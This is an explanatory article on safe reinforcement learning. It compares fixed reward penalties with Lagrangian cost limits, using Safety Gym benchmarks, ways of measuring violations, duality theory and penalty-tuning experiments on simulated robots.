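# Reward penalties and Lagrangian constraints in reinforcement learning: violations during and after training

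## What is the difference between penalising unsafe acts and limiting them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Some trials will be dangerous. A robot learning to cross a room may hit a person, and if passing close to people saves time, it may keep passing close to them after training. Designers have two main ways to prevent this. They can subtract a fixed amount from the score for every unsafe act, or they can set a limit on unsafe acts and have the training algorithm find the highest-scoring behaviour within that limit.

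A small robot on a square floor has to reach a goal. Eight circular hazard zones are scattered at random, often on the straight line to the goal. This task comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard test suite, whose *Goal* page gives the rules. At every time step, the agent receives sensor readings (the state) and picks an action, such as turning or driving forward. It then receives a reward, which is positive if the robot has moved closer to the goal and negative if it has moved away. The reward includes a bonus when the robot reaches the goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. The policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so two episodes under the same policy can go differently.

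At each step, the environment also returns a cost, separate from the reward, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The zones are only markings on the floor, so the robot can drive through them. That is often the quickest way to the goal, so the reward encourages the robot to incur cost.

### An exchange rate or an outcome

Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected cost per episode. The two ways of specifying safe behaviour are then:

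| | Fixed penalty | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| What training should maximise | J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), with λ constant | J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d |
| What the designer chooses | λ, the reward that one unsafe step forfeits | d, the largest expected cost per episode |
| What the designer learns only afterwards | how many unsafe steps remain | how much return the limit gives up |

With a penalty, then, the designer chooses an exchange rate between safety and success. With a limit, the designer chooses an outcome.

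As an invented example, suppose the robot could learn only three driving policies. A straight-line policy earns a return of 26 at a cost of 60, a policy that steers round most hazards earns 20 at a cost of 24, and a timid policy that hardly moves earns 5 at a cost of 2. Under a cost limit of 25, the steering policy is the best choice because it has the higher return of the two policies within the limit. A penalty of λ = 0.1 per unit of cost gives the three policies scores of 20, 17.6 and 4.8, which favours the straight-line policy. A penalty of λ = 1 gives −34, −4 and 3, which favours the timid policy. Only a λ between about 0.17 and 0.68 selects the steering policy, as the designer intended. The designer cannot work out that range from the limit of 25 alone, because it depends on the returns of policies that have not yet been trained.

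*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) raises two objections to fixed penalties. The first is that a designer cannot translate a safety requirement into the right λ, or check the translation, before running the algorithm. The second is that even a λ that makes the best policy safe does not ensure that the policies the agent passes through during training are safe.

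The right weight on cost also depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare two problems that differ only by a constant factor in their rewards. The best policy under the limit is the same in both, but the weight on cost has to grow by that factor in the problem with larger rewards. In the example above, multiplying every reward by ten raises the useful range of λ to 1.7–6.8, while the limit stays at 25.

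The limit can be formalised as a constrained Markov decision process, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and the probability P(s′|s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the constrained version by adding one or more cost functions C₁, …, C_m with corresponding limits d₁, …, d_m. A policy is feasible if each expected cost is at or below its limit, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

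Achiam and colleagues multiply the reward and cost of each step by a power of a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that later steps count for less. Ray and colleagues add up an episode's costs without discounting, so a limit of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. J_C is also an average, so a policy that spends nine of every ten episodes clear of every hazard and 250 steps of the tenth inside one has an expected cost of 25 and is feasible at d = 25. A designer can set a stricter constraint by bounding the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some figure, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each state. The standard benchmarks use the plain average.

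Ray and colleagues argue that a limit suits most safety requirements, because there is usually a point past which a system is safe enough and reducing its cost further brings no useful benefit. A penalty has no such point, so at λ = 0.5 an agent with a cost of 20 should still give up as much as 5 units of return to bring its cost down to 10. Under a limit of 25, the two costs are equally acceptable. Ignoring differences in cost below the limit seems right for wear on a robot's joints, but much less so for collisions with people.

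A limit does not help if the cost measures the wrong thing, and critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that the designer now has two functions to get wrong instead of one. In response, Ray and colleagues conjecture that a list of things not to do will carry over from one task to another better than a reward function does, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, but it supports keeping cost separate from reward more than it supports using a limit, because a designer can just as easily attach a fixed penalty to a separate cost.

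### How PPO and TRPO improve a policy

Most of the experiments build on one of two algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In both, the policy is a neural network whose weights θ determine how likely each action is in each state. In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes, for the simpler robots. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much more return the action leads to than the policy usually obtains from that state. It then changes θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely, and collects another batch with the new policy.

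The batch, however, comes from the old policy, so its estimates become less reliable the further the new policy moves from the old one, and one large step can ruin a policy that worked. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) therefore caps each step. It maximises the average advantage, weighted by the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, while keeping the KL divergence between the two policies (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) at or below a small number δ. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaces the cap with clipping. Once the probability ratio of a good action exceeds 1 + ε, with ε commonly 0.2, raising it further does not increase the objective. An action that had a probability of 0.10, for example, gains no more credit beyond 0.12. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization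 for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to TRPO's cap that avoids its computationally demanding second-order calculations. Limiting policy changes made a large difference on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no such limit, although a single task made the second average negative.

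TRPO also involved a choice between a penalty and a limit, but on the size of the policy change rather than on cost. The theory behind it called for a penalty on KL divergence, but TRPO uses a limit because the theoretical penalty coefficient made the steps tiny. The PPO paper adds that one coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even all of the training on a single problem.

To handle safety, these algorithms estimate a second advantage, for cost, from the same batch. They check whether the current policy meets the limit mainly by using the batch's average cost per episode, which is a noisy estimate when the batch has thirty episodes.

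### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Before 2019, researchers tested safe reinforcement learning on environments of their own choosing, which made methods hard to compare. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to fix this. It has three simulated robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, so both turning and going straight take coordination. Doggo has four legs and twelve joints, and has to learn to walk as well as to avoid things. Each robot can be given any of three tasks. In Goal, it travels to a series of target positions. In Button, it presses whichever button is lit. In Push, it pushes a box into a target area.

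Besides the hazard zones, the agent must avoid fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. In the experiments, a single cost signal covers them all. It is 1 for a step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe, level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many. This makes 27 environments, 18 of them with costs. The simulator redraws the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route, but the layouts it meets after training come from the same random generator as those it trained on.

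Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, or 2.5% of the steps. In a later rebuild of the suite, a PPO agent that ignores cost ends up with a cost of about 48 per episode with Point in the level 1 Goal task and about 399 with Car in the level 1 Button task. The limit still permits many unsafe steps over a whole run. Point and Car trained for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a run that stays exactly at the limit contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

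A limit of 25 became customary, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still uses it. But Stooke and colleagues tried limits from 50 to 200 on the harder Doggo tasks, and *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) sets the limit at 0. Lagrangian methods, which adjust λ during training, failed to reach a reasonable reward at that limit. Results at 25 therefore show only how a method performs at one fairly lenient setting.

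By 2023 Safety Gym was widely used but, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Navigation* page, nobody maintained it, and the software linking it to its physics engine, MuJoCo, had not been updated since 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it to run directly on MuJoCo. They added two robots, Racecar and Ant; new tasks called Run, Circle and Velocity; multi-agent tasks; tasks in which the agent sees only camera images; and a pair of simulated robotic hands. A companion library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms in a common format, all with a limit of 25. Ji and colleagues also changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots, which had tended to shake, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable, even on tasks with the same name.

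The velocity tasks are the most distinct addition. Six robots, among them Hopper, Humanoid and Swimmer, earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost of 1 on each step above a speed threshold. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the threshold is half the top speed the robot reaches after a million steps of unconstrained PPO training. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so the best policy runs just under the threshold. There are no obstacles or changing layouts, whereas in the navigation tasks the cost of an episode varies with where the hazards lie. The thresholds have also changed between versions of the suite. Hopper's doubled from about 0.37 to 0.74 and Humanoid's fell from about 2.35 to 1.41, so comparing velocity results from different papers requires knowing which version each one used.

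### Counting violations

Whether a method broke the limit depends on what researchers measure. The most direct measure is episodic cost, the sum of costs in an episode. Researchers average it over a batch of episodes and plot it during training. Where the curve is above the limit d, the policy at that point in training violates the limit on average.

A curve is hard to compare across dozens of environments, so Ray and colleagues condense it into the cost rate, which is the training run's total cost divided by its total steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the target is 25/1,000 = 0.025, and a run meets this target if and only if its average cost per episode is within the limit. Stooke and colleagues instead take the amount by which average episodic cost exceeds d at each round of training, counting it as zero if the cost is below d, and add up these amounts. The last measure,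 final-policy cost, is the average episodic cost of the policy that training produces.

These measures can disagree sharply. Here are three invented runs with a limit of 25, each with six batches of equal size, taking the last batch to represent the final policy:

| Run | Average episodic cost, batch by batch | Cost rate | Summed excess | Final-policy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 25 |
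| Swinging | 5, 45, 5, 45, 5, 45 | 0.025 | 60 | 45 |
| Bad start | 70, 40, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.025 | 60 | 10 |

All three runs have the same cost rate, because low cost in one batch offsets high cost in another. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings can match a steady one on cost rate while being clearly worse. Summed excess separates the steady run from the other two, but it is the same for those two, even though one ends in violation and the other ends well inside the limit. Final-policy cost differs across all three, but for the swinging run it is partly luck. If the designer had stopped that run one batch earlier, its final policy would have had a cost of 5 and looked the safest of the three.

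Ray and colleagues prefer cost rate because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether above or below the limit. This is hard to dispute if each unsafe step is a small collision, since collisions within the budget do as much harm as those beyond it. Summed excess makes more sense when the limit marks a real tolerance, such as the wear a machine can withstand between services. Because summed excess grows with the number of training rounds, it can be used to compare only runs of similar length. Cost rate can be used to compare runs of somewhat different lengths, but in a very long run, a dangerous start barely raises it.

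Cost rate and summed excess describe training, while final-policy cost describes what comes after. Stooke and colleagues write the two requirements as separate problems. In one, only the final policy has to satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d. In the other, every policy during training has to satisfy it, starting with the untrained network π₀. The second is far harder, because no algorithm can comply from the start if the untrained policy already exceeds the limit. An agent that learns about hazards only by running into them, as agents under PPO and TRPO do, also has to keep incurring some cost to learn.

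A method can do well on one requirement and less well on the other. The 2023 method with a limit of 0 keeps its weight on cost constant during training, partly to encourage exploration, and so accepts some violations. At test time it adjusts the weight, and there are fewer violations. Actions are also chosen differently at test time. A policy in training draws its actions at random from its probabilities, while that paper's evaluation uses the average action in each state, over 50 episodes. Ji and colleagues evaluate finished policies over 10 rounds. With samples of that size, a measured final-policy cost of 24 or 26 is weak evidence of whether the true average is below or above 25.

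Which requirement matters depends on where training takes place. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so a designer can judge a method by its final policy alone. Achiam and colleagues consider an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product on the factory floor, with people working nearby. Even the first unsafe movement can injure someone in that setting.

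## In theory, do a fixed penalty and a Lagrange multiplier lead to the same policy?

The two methods are nearly equivalent in theory. Suppose for now that violations during training do not matter, and that an algorithm can always find the best policy for any given objective. There is then a fixed penalty at which the best feasible policy also earns the highest penalised score. However, other policies may earn the same score at that penalty, including policies that break the limit.

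An invented example with two policies shows this. Policy A has a return of 10 and a cost of 40 per episode, policy B has a return of 6 and a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. A breaks the limit. B is feasible but leaves 15 units of permitted cost unspent. The agent can do better by tossing a coin at the start of each episode and following A on heads and B on tails. This mixture has an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of exactly 25. More of A would break the limit and less of A would give up return, so the half-and-half mixture is the best feasible policy. (Half of its episodes still cost 40, which a limit on the average permits.)

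### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines return, cost and limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The constrained problem is the same as finding the maximum over π of the minimum over λ of L(π, λ). This is a game in which the agent picks a policy π to make L large, and an opponent then picks the Lagrange multiplier λ to make L small. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The agent should therefore pick the feasible policy with the highest return.

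If the opponent moves first, the agent already knows λ when it chooses a policy. λd is then a constant, so the agent only has to maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), which is the fixed-penalty objective. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that the agent can reach at a given λ. The opponent's task, called the dual problem, is to find λ*, the value of λ that minimises D(λ). In the example, A gives L = 10 − 15λ and B gives L = 6 + 15λ, and D(λ) is the larger of the two. D(λ) is smallest where they are equal, at λ* = 4/30 (about 0.133), where both are 8. A is the best policy under any smaller fixed penalty, and B is the best under any larger one.

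λ* is also a price. Raising the limit by one unit lets the agent follow A in another thirtieth of its episodes, which adds 4/30 to its return. If the agent forfeits less than that for each unit of cost, it incurs more cost than the limit allows. If it forfeits more, it leaves some of the allowance unspent. With a limit above 40 the agent could follow A all the time, so the limit would not bind and the price would be zero.

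In this example, λ* is 0.133 for every limit between 10 and 40. The best policy follows A in a third of its episodes at a limit of 20, and in five sixths of them at a limit of 35. Using λ* as a fixed penalty therefore wouldn't specify which limit to meet, even if the designer knew λ* exactly.

### The zero duality gap

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so D(λ) is at least as large as the best feasible return for every λ. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and the best feasible return. If the agent had to choose A or B without mixing them, its best feasible return would be 6 while the smallest D(λ) would still be 8, so the gap would be 2. Mixing raises the best feasible return to 8, which closes the gap.

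Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds in general for discounted returns and costs. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that the policy can be any probability distribution over actions in each state, and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). B satisfies Slater's condition here because its cost is 15 units below the limit.

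Return and cost depend on the policy in a complicated way, because changing the action probabilities in one state alters which states the agent visits afterwards. The proof avoids this difficulty by describing a policy through its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, and the set of achievable occupation measures is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable measures is also achievable. The constrained problem is therefore a linear programme, and the best return is a concave function of the cost limit. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity makes the duality gap zero.

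Convexity also means the agent does not need to toss a coin at the start of each episode and remember the result. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows how to construct a memoryless policy with the same expected return and cost as the coin toss. In each state, the new policy picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the time the mixture spends in the state. In a state that A visits often and B rarely, the policy therefore acts mostly like A, so it is not a plain average of A's and B's action probabilities.

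Neural networks weaken the guarantee. Paternain and colleagues consider a network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε in every state, and prove that the loss is then at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is 100ε multiplied by a term that grows with the rewards and with λ*. They describe this as almost no loss, which is fair for a very flexible network. But they also note that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot imitate every policy. Such a network could fail to represent the half-and-half mixture. If A drives straight on in some state and B turns sharply, a bell curve centred between the two will mostly produce slight turns, which may be worse than either.

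They illustrate both the theorem and its limits with a small grid world, where the agent must reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly. When the policy had to treat neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and with very coarse groupings the agent could not learn the task.

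Their convergence result also assumes that training comes close to the best policy for each λ. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, do not make that assumption, but they prove only that their method converges to a feasible policy, not necessarily the best one, if every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible. The gap can also return if the designer wants the limit to hold across a range of possible dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

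### Equal value does not mean the same policy

A zero gap means only that two numbers are equal, though it is often taken to mean more. It does not guarantee that Lagrangian training will converge to the optimal policy given infinite data, although Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) write in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that it does. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best feasible policies are always among those with the highest penalised score at λ*, but other policies can tie with them. At λ* = 0.133, A, B and every mixture of them have the same penalised score of 4.67, so an algorithm could return A, with a cost of 40, and still have solved the penalised problem perfectly.

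A tie like this occurs whenever the best feasible policy has to randomise. A constrained problem may have no deterministic optimal policy, but the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has one. Some deterministic policy must therefore tie with the randomised policy at λ*. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only the same even mixture gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, the half-and-half mixture of A and B gives L = 8 whatever λ is, whereas an opponent choosing λ would raise it against A and lower it against B.

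In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent patrols two regions connected through a base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. At every step it has two permitted moves, and choosing between them with equal probability solves the problem. No fixed weights on the time spent in the two regions single out that solution. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region for good. If both are exactly 1, all policies tie. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) conclude more generally that a reward that depends only on state and action and does not change over time cannot express every problem in a class that includes constrained ones.

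Ties do not always arise, however. If the example also included a policy C with a return of 9 and a cost of 25, C would beat the mixture, and any fixed penalty between about 0.067 and 0.2 would make it the single best policy. The penalty and the limit would then lead to the same policy. A robot that can steer a little closer to a hazard or a little further away may well have intermediate policies like this, so the problem could be milder in practice than the patrol example suggests. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread, though, because constrained problems often need randomised solutions.

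When policies tie, one remedy is to average all the policies that a Lagrangian method passes through in training, but with neural networks this would mean storing every one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes λ as an input, and they keep updating λ after training. The agent then switches policy as its excess cost builds up or falls, and the limit holds on average over a long run, although any single policy it uses doesn't have to be the best one.

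### Penalising only the excess

A penalty can avoid the tie if it applies only to cost above the limit. The objective is then

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d),

where κ is a constant. Below the limit, cost is free. These are the scores in the two-policy example:

| Penalty | Coefficient | A | Half-and-half | B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all cost | 0.1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| On all cost | 4/30 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | every mixture ties |
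| On all cost | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| On the excess | 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | A |
| On the excess | 4/30 | 8 | 8 | 6 | A ties with the mixture |
| On the excess | 0.2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | half-and-half |

Every coefficient on the excess above 4/30 (about 0.133), however large, gives the right answer. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty, because a finite coefficient recovers the constrained solution exactly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) base their P3O algorithm on it in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and state that the coefficient κ must be at least as large as the greatest Lagrange multiplier. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) require it to be strictly larger in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*. The example supports the stricter condition, since at exactly 4/30 policy A does as well as the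 mixture.

The penalty needs its sharp corner at the limit. If the penalty is instead κ times the square of the excess, the best policy in the example overshoots the limit by 0.067/κ, which is 6.7 units at κ = 0.01 and stays above zero however large κ is. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) avoids this by adding a squared term to an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier enforces the limit, while the squared term pushes harder when the policy violates it and vanishes once the policy is feasible. The squared term doesn't change the first-order conditions for a solution.

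The penalty must also apply to the excess of the average cost over the limit. Penalising each episode's excess is easier to build into a reward, but it changes the result. Every episode under A is then 15 over the limit, and the half-and-half mixture is penalised in half its episodes, so its score is again halfway between those of A and B. A scores highest if the coefficient is below 4/15, and B does if it is above. The exact penalty works only because the algorithm estimates average cost from a whole batch and applies the penalty to that estimate. In this respect P3O is closer to a Lagrangian method than to a fixed penalty, even though its coefficient can stay constant.

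It still requires some knowledge of λ*. Zhang and colleagues point out that κ has to exceed an unknown number, but that too large a κ magnifies the error from using the old policy's data to evaluate the new one. They either raise κ gradually or rescale the advantages so that one value of κ works for several tasks.

If the limit is zero, all cost is excess, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies when a constant penalty for reaching a failure state gives the same solutions as a ban on failure, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) confirms that a large enough penalty does. The match is only approximate if the objective also rewards random actions, as it does in some algorithms to encourage exploration. In theory, then, a designer who wants no collisions has much less reason to avoid a fixed penalty than one who allows 25 unsafe steps.

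### The case that weighted sums miss trade-offs

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) go further in *Position*, which urges deep learning researchers to prefer constraints to fixed penalties. They argue that for some problems no coefficient makes the constrained solution even tied for best under the penalty. In their example, x lies between 0 and π/2, and the aim is to minimise a loss of cos x while keeping a cost of sin x at or below a limit, for example 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. But for every c below 1, the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is lowest at x = π/2, where the cost exceeds the limit. For every c above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, where none of the allowed cost is used. At c = 1 these two points tie for lowest, and the sum at x = π/6 is still higher. In general, minimising a weighted sum cannot reach solutions where the curve of best trade-offs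 is not convex.

Randomised policies fill in such dents. In the cosine example, choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 by coin toss gives an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.5, far better than the loss of 0.87 without randomising. Nobody who could randomise would want the solution that the penalty misses. Similarly, if we add a policy with a return of 7 and a cost of 25 to the two-policy example, no fixed penalty makes it the best, but an equal mixture of the original two policies earns 8 at the same cost. The strong form of the objection therefore fails for unrestricted policies in reinforcement learning. Every best trade-off is among the highest-scoring policies at some λ, so only the problem of ties remains.

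The objection applies again when the agent cannot randomise freely, either because its network is too limited or because the designer wants a deterministic final policy. Some designers do, and evaluations that use the average action in each state already test something close to one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomisation is hard to justify where people expect an explanation for each decision, as with a self-driving car. But the Lagrangian method then has difficulty too, since for any given λ it poses the same problem as a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that plain multiplier updates do not converge in their cosine example. They recover the right x only with damped updates, which are related to the PID method, so the example supports damping at least as much as it supports constraints.

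Their other main argument is that a coefficient sets an exchange rate between reward and cost, not a level of cost. This argument does not depend on dents, and the two-policy example supports it, since the same coefficient applies to every limit from 10 to 40. They add that lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision. They exempt penalties on violations, such as the exact penalty above, from their criticism.

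### Finding λ*, and the cost of looking for it

All of this describes the optimum. In a real problem the designer cannot calculate λ* before training, so a Lagrangian method searches for it. At any λ, the slope of D(λ) is d − J_C(π), where π is the agent's best response, so the method can move downhill by measuring cost alone:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where the step size η sets how fast λ moves. Start the example at λ = 0 with η = 0.001, and let the agent find its best response immediately. It chooses A, which is 15 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.015 per round. The agent stays with A for nine rounds, each at a cost of 40, before λ reaches 0.135 and B becomes the better choice. From then on λ moves back and forth around 0.133 and the policy alternates with it.

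Paternain and colleagues bound the number of updates D(λ) needs to come close to its minimum, but they don't bound the cost the agent incurs during those updates. If a designer happened to fix the penalty at 0.135 from the start, the agent would avoid those nine rounds in violation. It would then follow B throughout and get a return of 6, although the limit allows 8.

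## How much depends on the size of a fixed penalty?

In the two-policy example, a slight change in the penalty switches the agent from one policy to the other. Most real tasks allow many behaviours in between, so a small error in the penalty may matter less. Ray and colleagues still expect that an agent will learn to act unsafely if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

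### Experiments with constant penalties

Achiam and colleagues tested three fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task in which a four-legged robot earns reward by running in a wide circle. The safe region is narrower than the circle and has no walls, so a robot that follows the whole circle keeps incurring cost. They trained the robot with TRPO and subtracted 1, 5 or 50 times the cost from its reward. The cost also included the predicted probability of entering the unsafe region soon. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it minimised cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which computes a new weight on cost at every update, kept the cost near the limit on the same task and still earned reward. If a good fixed penalty exists for Ant-Circle, it is probably between 1 and 5, but Achiam and colleagues did not test any values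 in that range.

Tessler and colleagues ran a broader test on six simulated robots. The aim was to prolong the life of the motors, so the limit was an average torque of 25%. They trained each robot with PPO for a million steps, using either a constant λ or an adaptive one that started at zero. These are the results for three of the robots:

| λ | HalfCheetah torque | HalfCheetah return | Humanoid torque | Humanoid return | Ant torque | Ant return |
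|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 2,990 | 28.6% | 617 | 36.7% | 1,313 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8% | 2,462 | 28.1% | 617 | 35.9% | 1,234 |
| 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 28.5% | 1,152 | 16.6% | 1,012 |
| 100 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 30.5% | 119 | 16.7% | 957 |
| Adaptive | 26.7% | 1,547 | 24.3% | 606 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

A penalty of 0.1 works well on Ant, where the agent keeps about three quarters of its return and torque stays well below the limit. The same penalty eliminates HalfCheetah's return, and on Humanoid it leaves torque above the limit.

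Even λ = 100 fails on Humanoid, where torque ends up higher than with no penalty. A likely reason is that an episode ends when the robot falls. The penalty adds up over each episode, but the limit applies to the average torque, so a robot that falls quickly avoids most of the penalty without reducing its average torque. The low return of 119 fits this explanation, because Humanoid gets a bonus for every step it stays upright.

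The adaptive λ did not always meet the limit either, ending slightly over it on HalfCheetah, Hopper (26%) and Walker (25.2%). On Walker, even the agent with no penalty finished within the limit, at 24.6%, and it earned a reward of 3,364, compared with 592 for the adaptive version.

Some of the differences are probably chance. A penalty of 0.00001 is too small to affect what the agent should do, yet Swimmer's torque was 37.4% with it and 30.4% without it, and Hopper's return was a third lower with it. HalfCheetah's collapse at 0.1 is much too large to be chance. But 0.1 is ten thousand times 0.00001, and a penalty between the two might have worked well for HalfCheetah. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of these penalties suits all six robots, but little evidence of how well a carefully tuned penalty would do on each. Researchers still space their penalties widely. *Provably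 Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares its method with penalties of 1 and 1,000.

### Scale and switching points

A fixed penalty is hard to choose partly because of the scale of the rewards. Tessler and colleagues suggest that robots with high returns need larger penalties, and that the same penalty can drastically change the behaviour of robots with low returns. Their results fit this only loosely. HalfCheetah earned more than twice as much as Ant without a penalty, yet a penalty of 0.1 ruined HalfCheetah, not Ant. Total return is therefore a poor guide to λ*, the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth.

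The effect of a penalty coefficient also depends on the size of the cost it multiplies. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent has to explore as evenly as possible while avoiding holes. When the cost for each hole was smaller, it took a larger coefficient to get similar results.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight constant penalty multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, on models that learn a new task from the record of their own recent episodes, without any change to their weights. The tolerable range varied with the task and the robot. The models kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return with multipliers up to 1 in a small grid world, up to 10 in the Goal task with the Car robot, and up to 30 in the same task with the Point robot.

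Some tasks are less sensitive to the size of the penalty. *MC-CPO* (2026) found no difference between five penalties from 0.05 to 5 in its larger simulations of a tutoring system. This doesn't mean that all five worked, because the tutor would behave equally badly under each of them if the reward for keeping students engaged outweighed even the largest penalty.

Problems of scale would be easy to correct if cost always responded gradually to λ. How gradually it responds depends on the shape of the trade-off between return and cost. As an invented example, suppose that the best return available at an average cost of c per episode is 10√c. The agent then maximises 10√c − λc, which it does at c = 25/λ². Now suppose that the best return is about 1.53c^0.9, which is closer to a straight line. The best cost is then c = 25/λ¹⁰. A penalty of 1 gives a cost of 25 in both cases, but the effect of a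 10% error is very different:

| Penalty | Cost if the best return is 10√c | Cost if the best return is 1.53c^0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31 | 72 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 10 |

If the trade-off is exactly a straight line, cost stays the same until λ reaches the line's slope, then jumps from one end of the line to the other, as it does with mixtures of A and B. The Ant-Circle results look like such a jump, although a failure to learn could produce the same pattern.

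A designer can search for the right penalty coefficient by training repeatedly with different values. Ramirez and colleagues count the runs this takes in an example from outside reinforcement learning, training a neural network with at least half of its connections removed. The search started with one coefficient that was too weak and one that was too strong, and took five more runs, halving the interval each time. A method with an adaptive multiplier needed one run, and in two timing tests such methods added about 5% and 2% to the time of a single run. Halving is less reliable in reinforcement learning because two runs with the same penalty can end at quite different costs. If there are several kinds of cost, the designer also has to tune their coefficients together.

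### Penalties that stop the agent from learning

HalfCheetah's collapse probably has another cause. If the penalty counted torque on the same scale as the 25% limit, λ = 0.1 would subtract only about 38 points per 1,000-step episode from the policy that earned 2,990. That policy would still score far more than the one the agent ended up with. The agent's return was −0.4 because it failed to find a much better policy, not because the penalty made that return the best choice.

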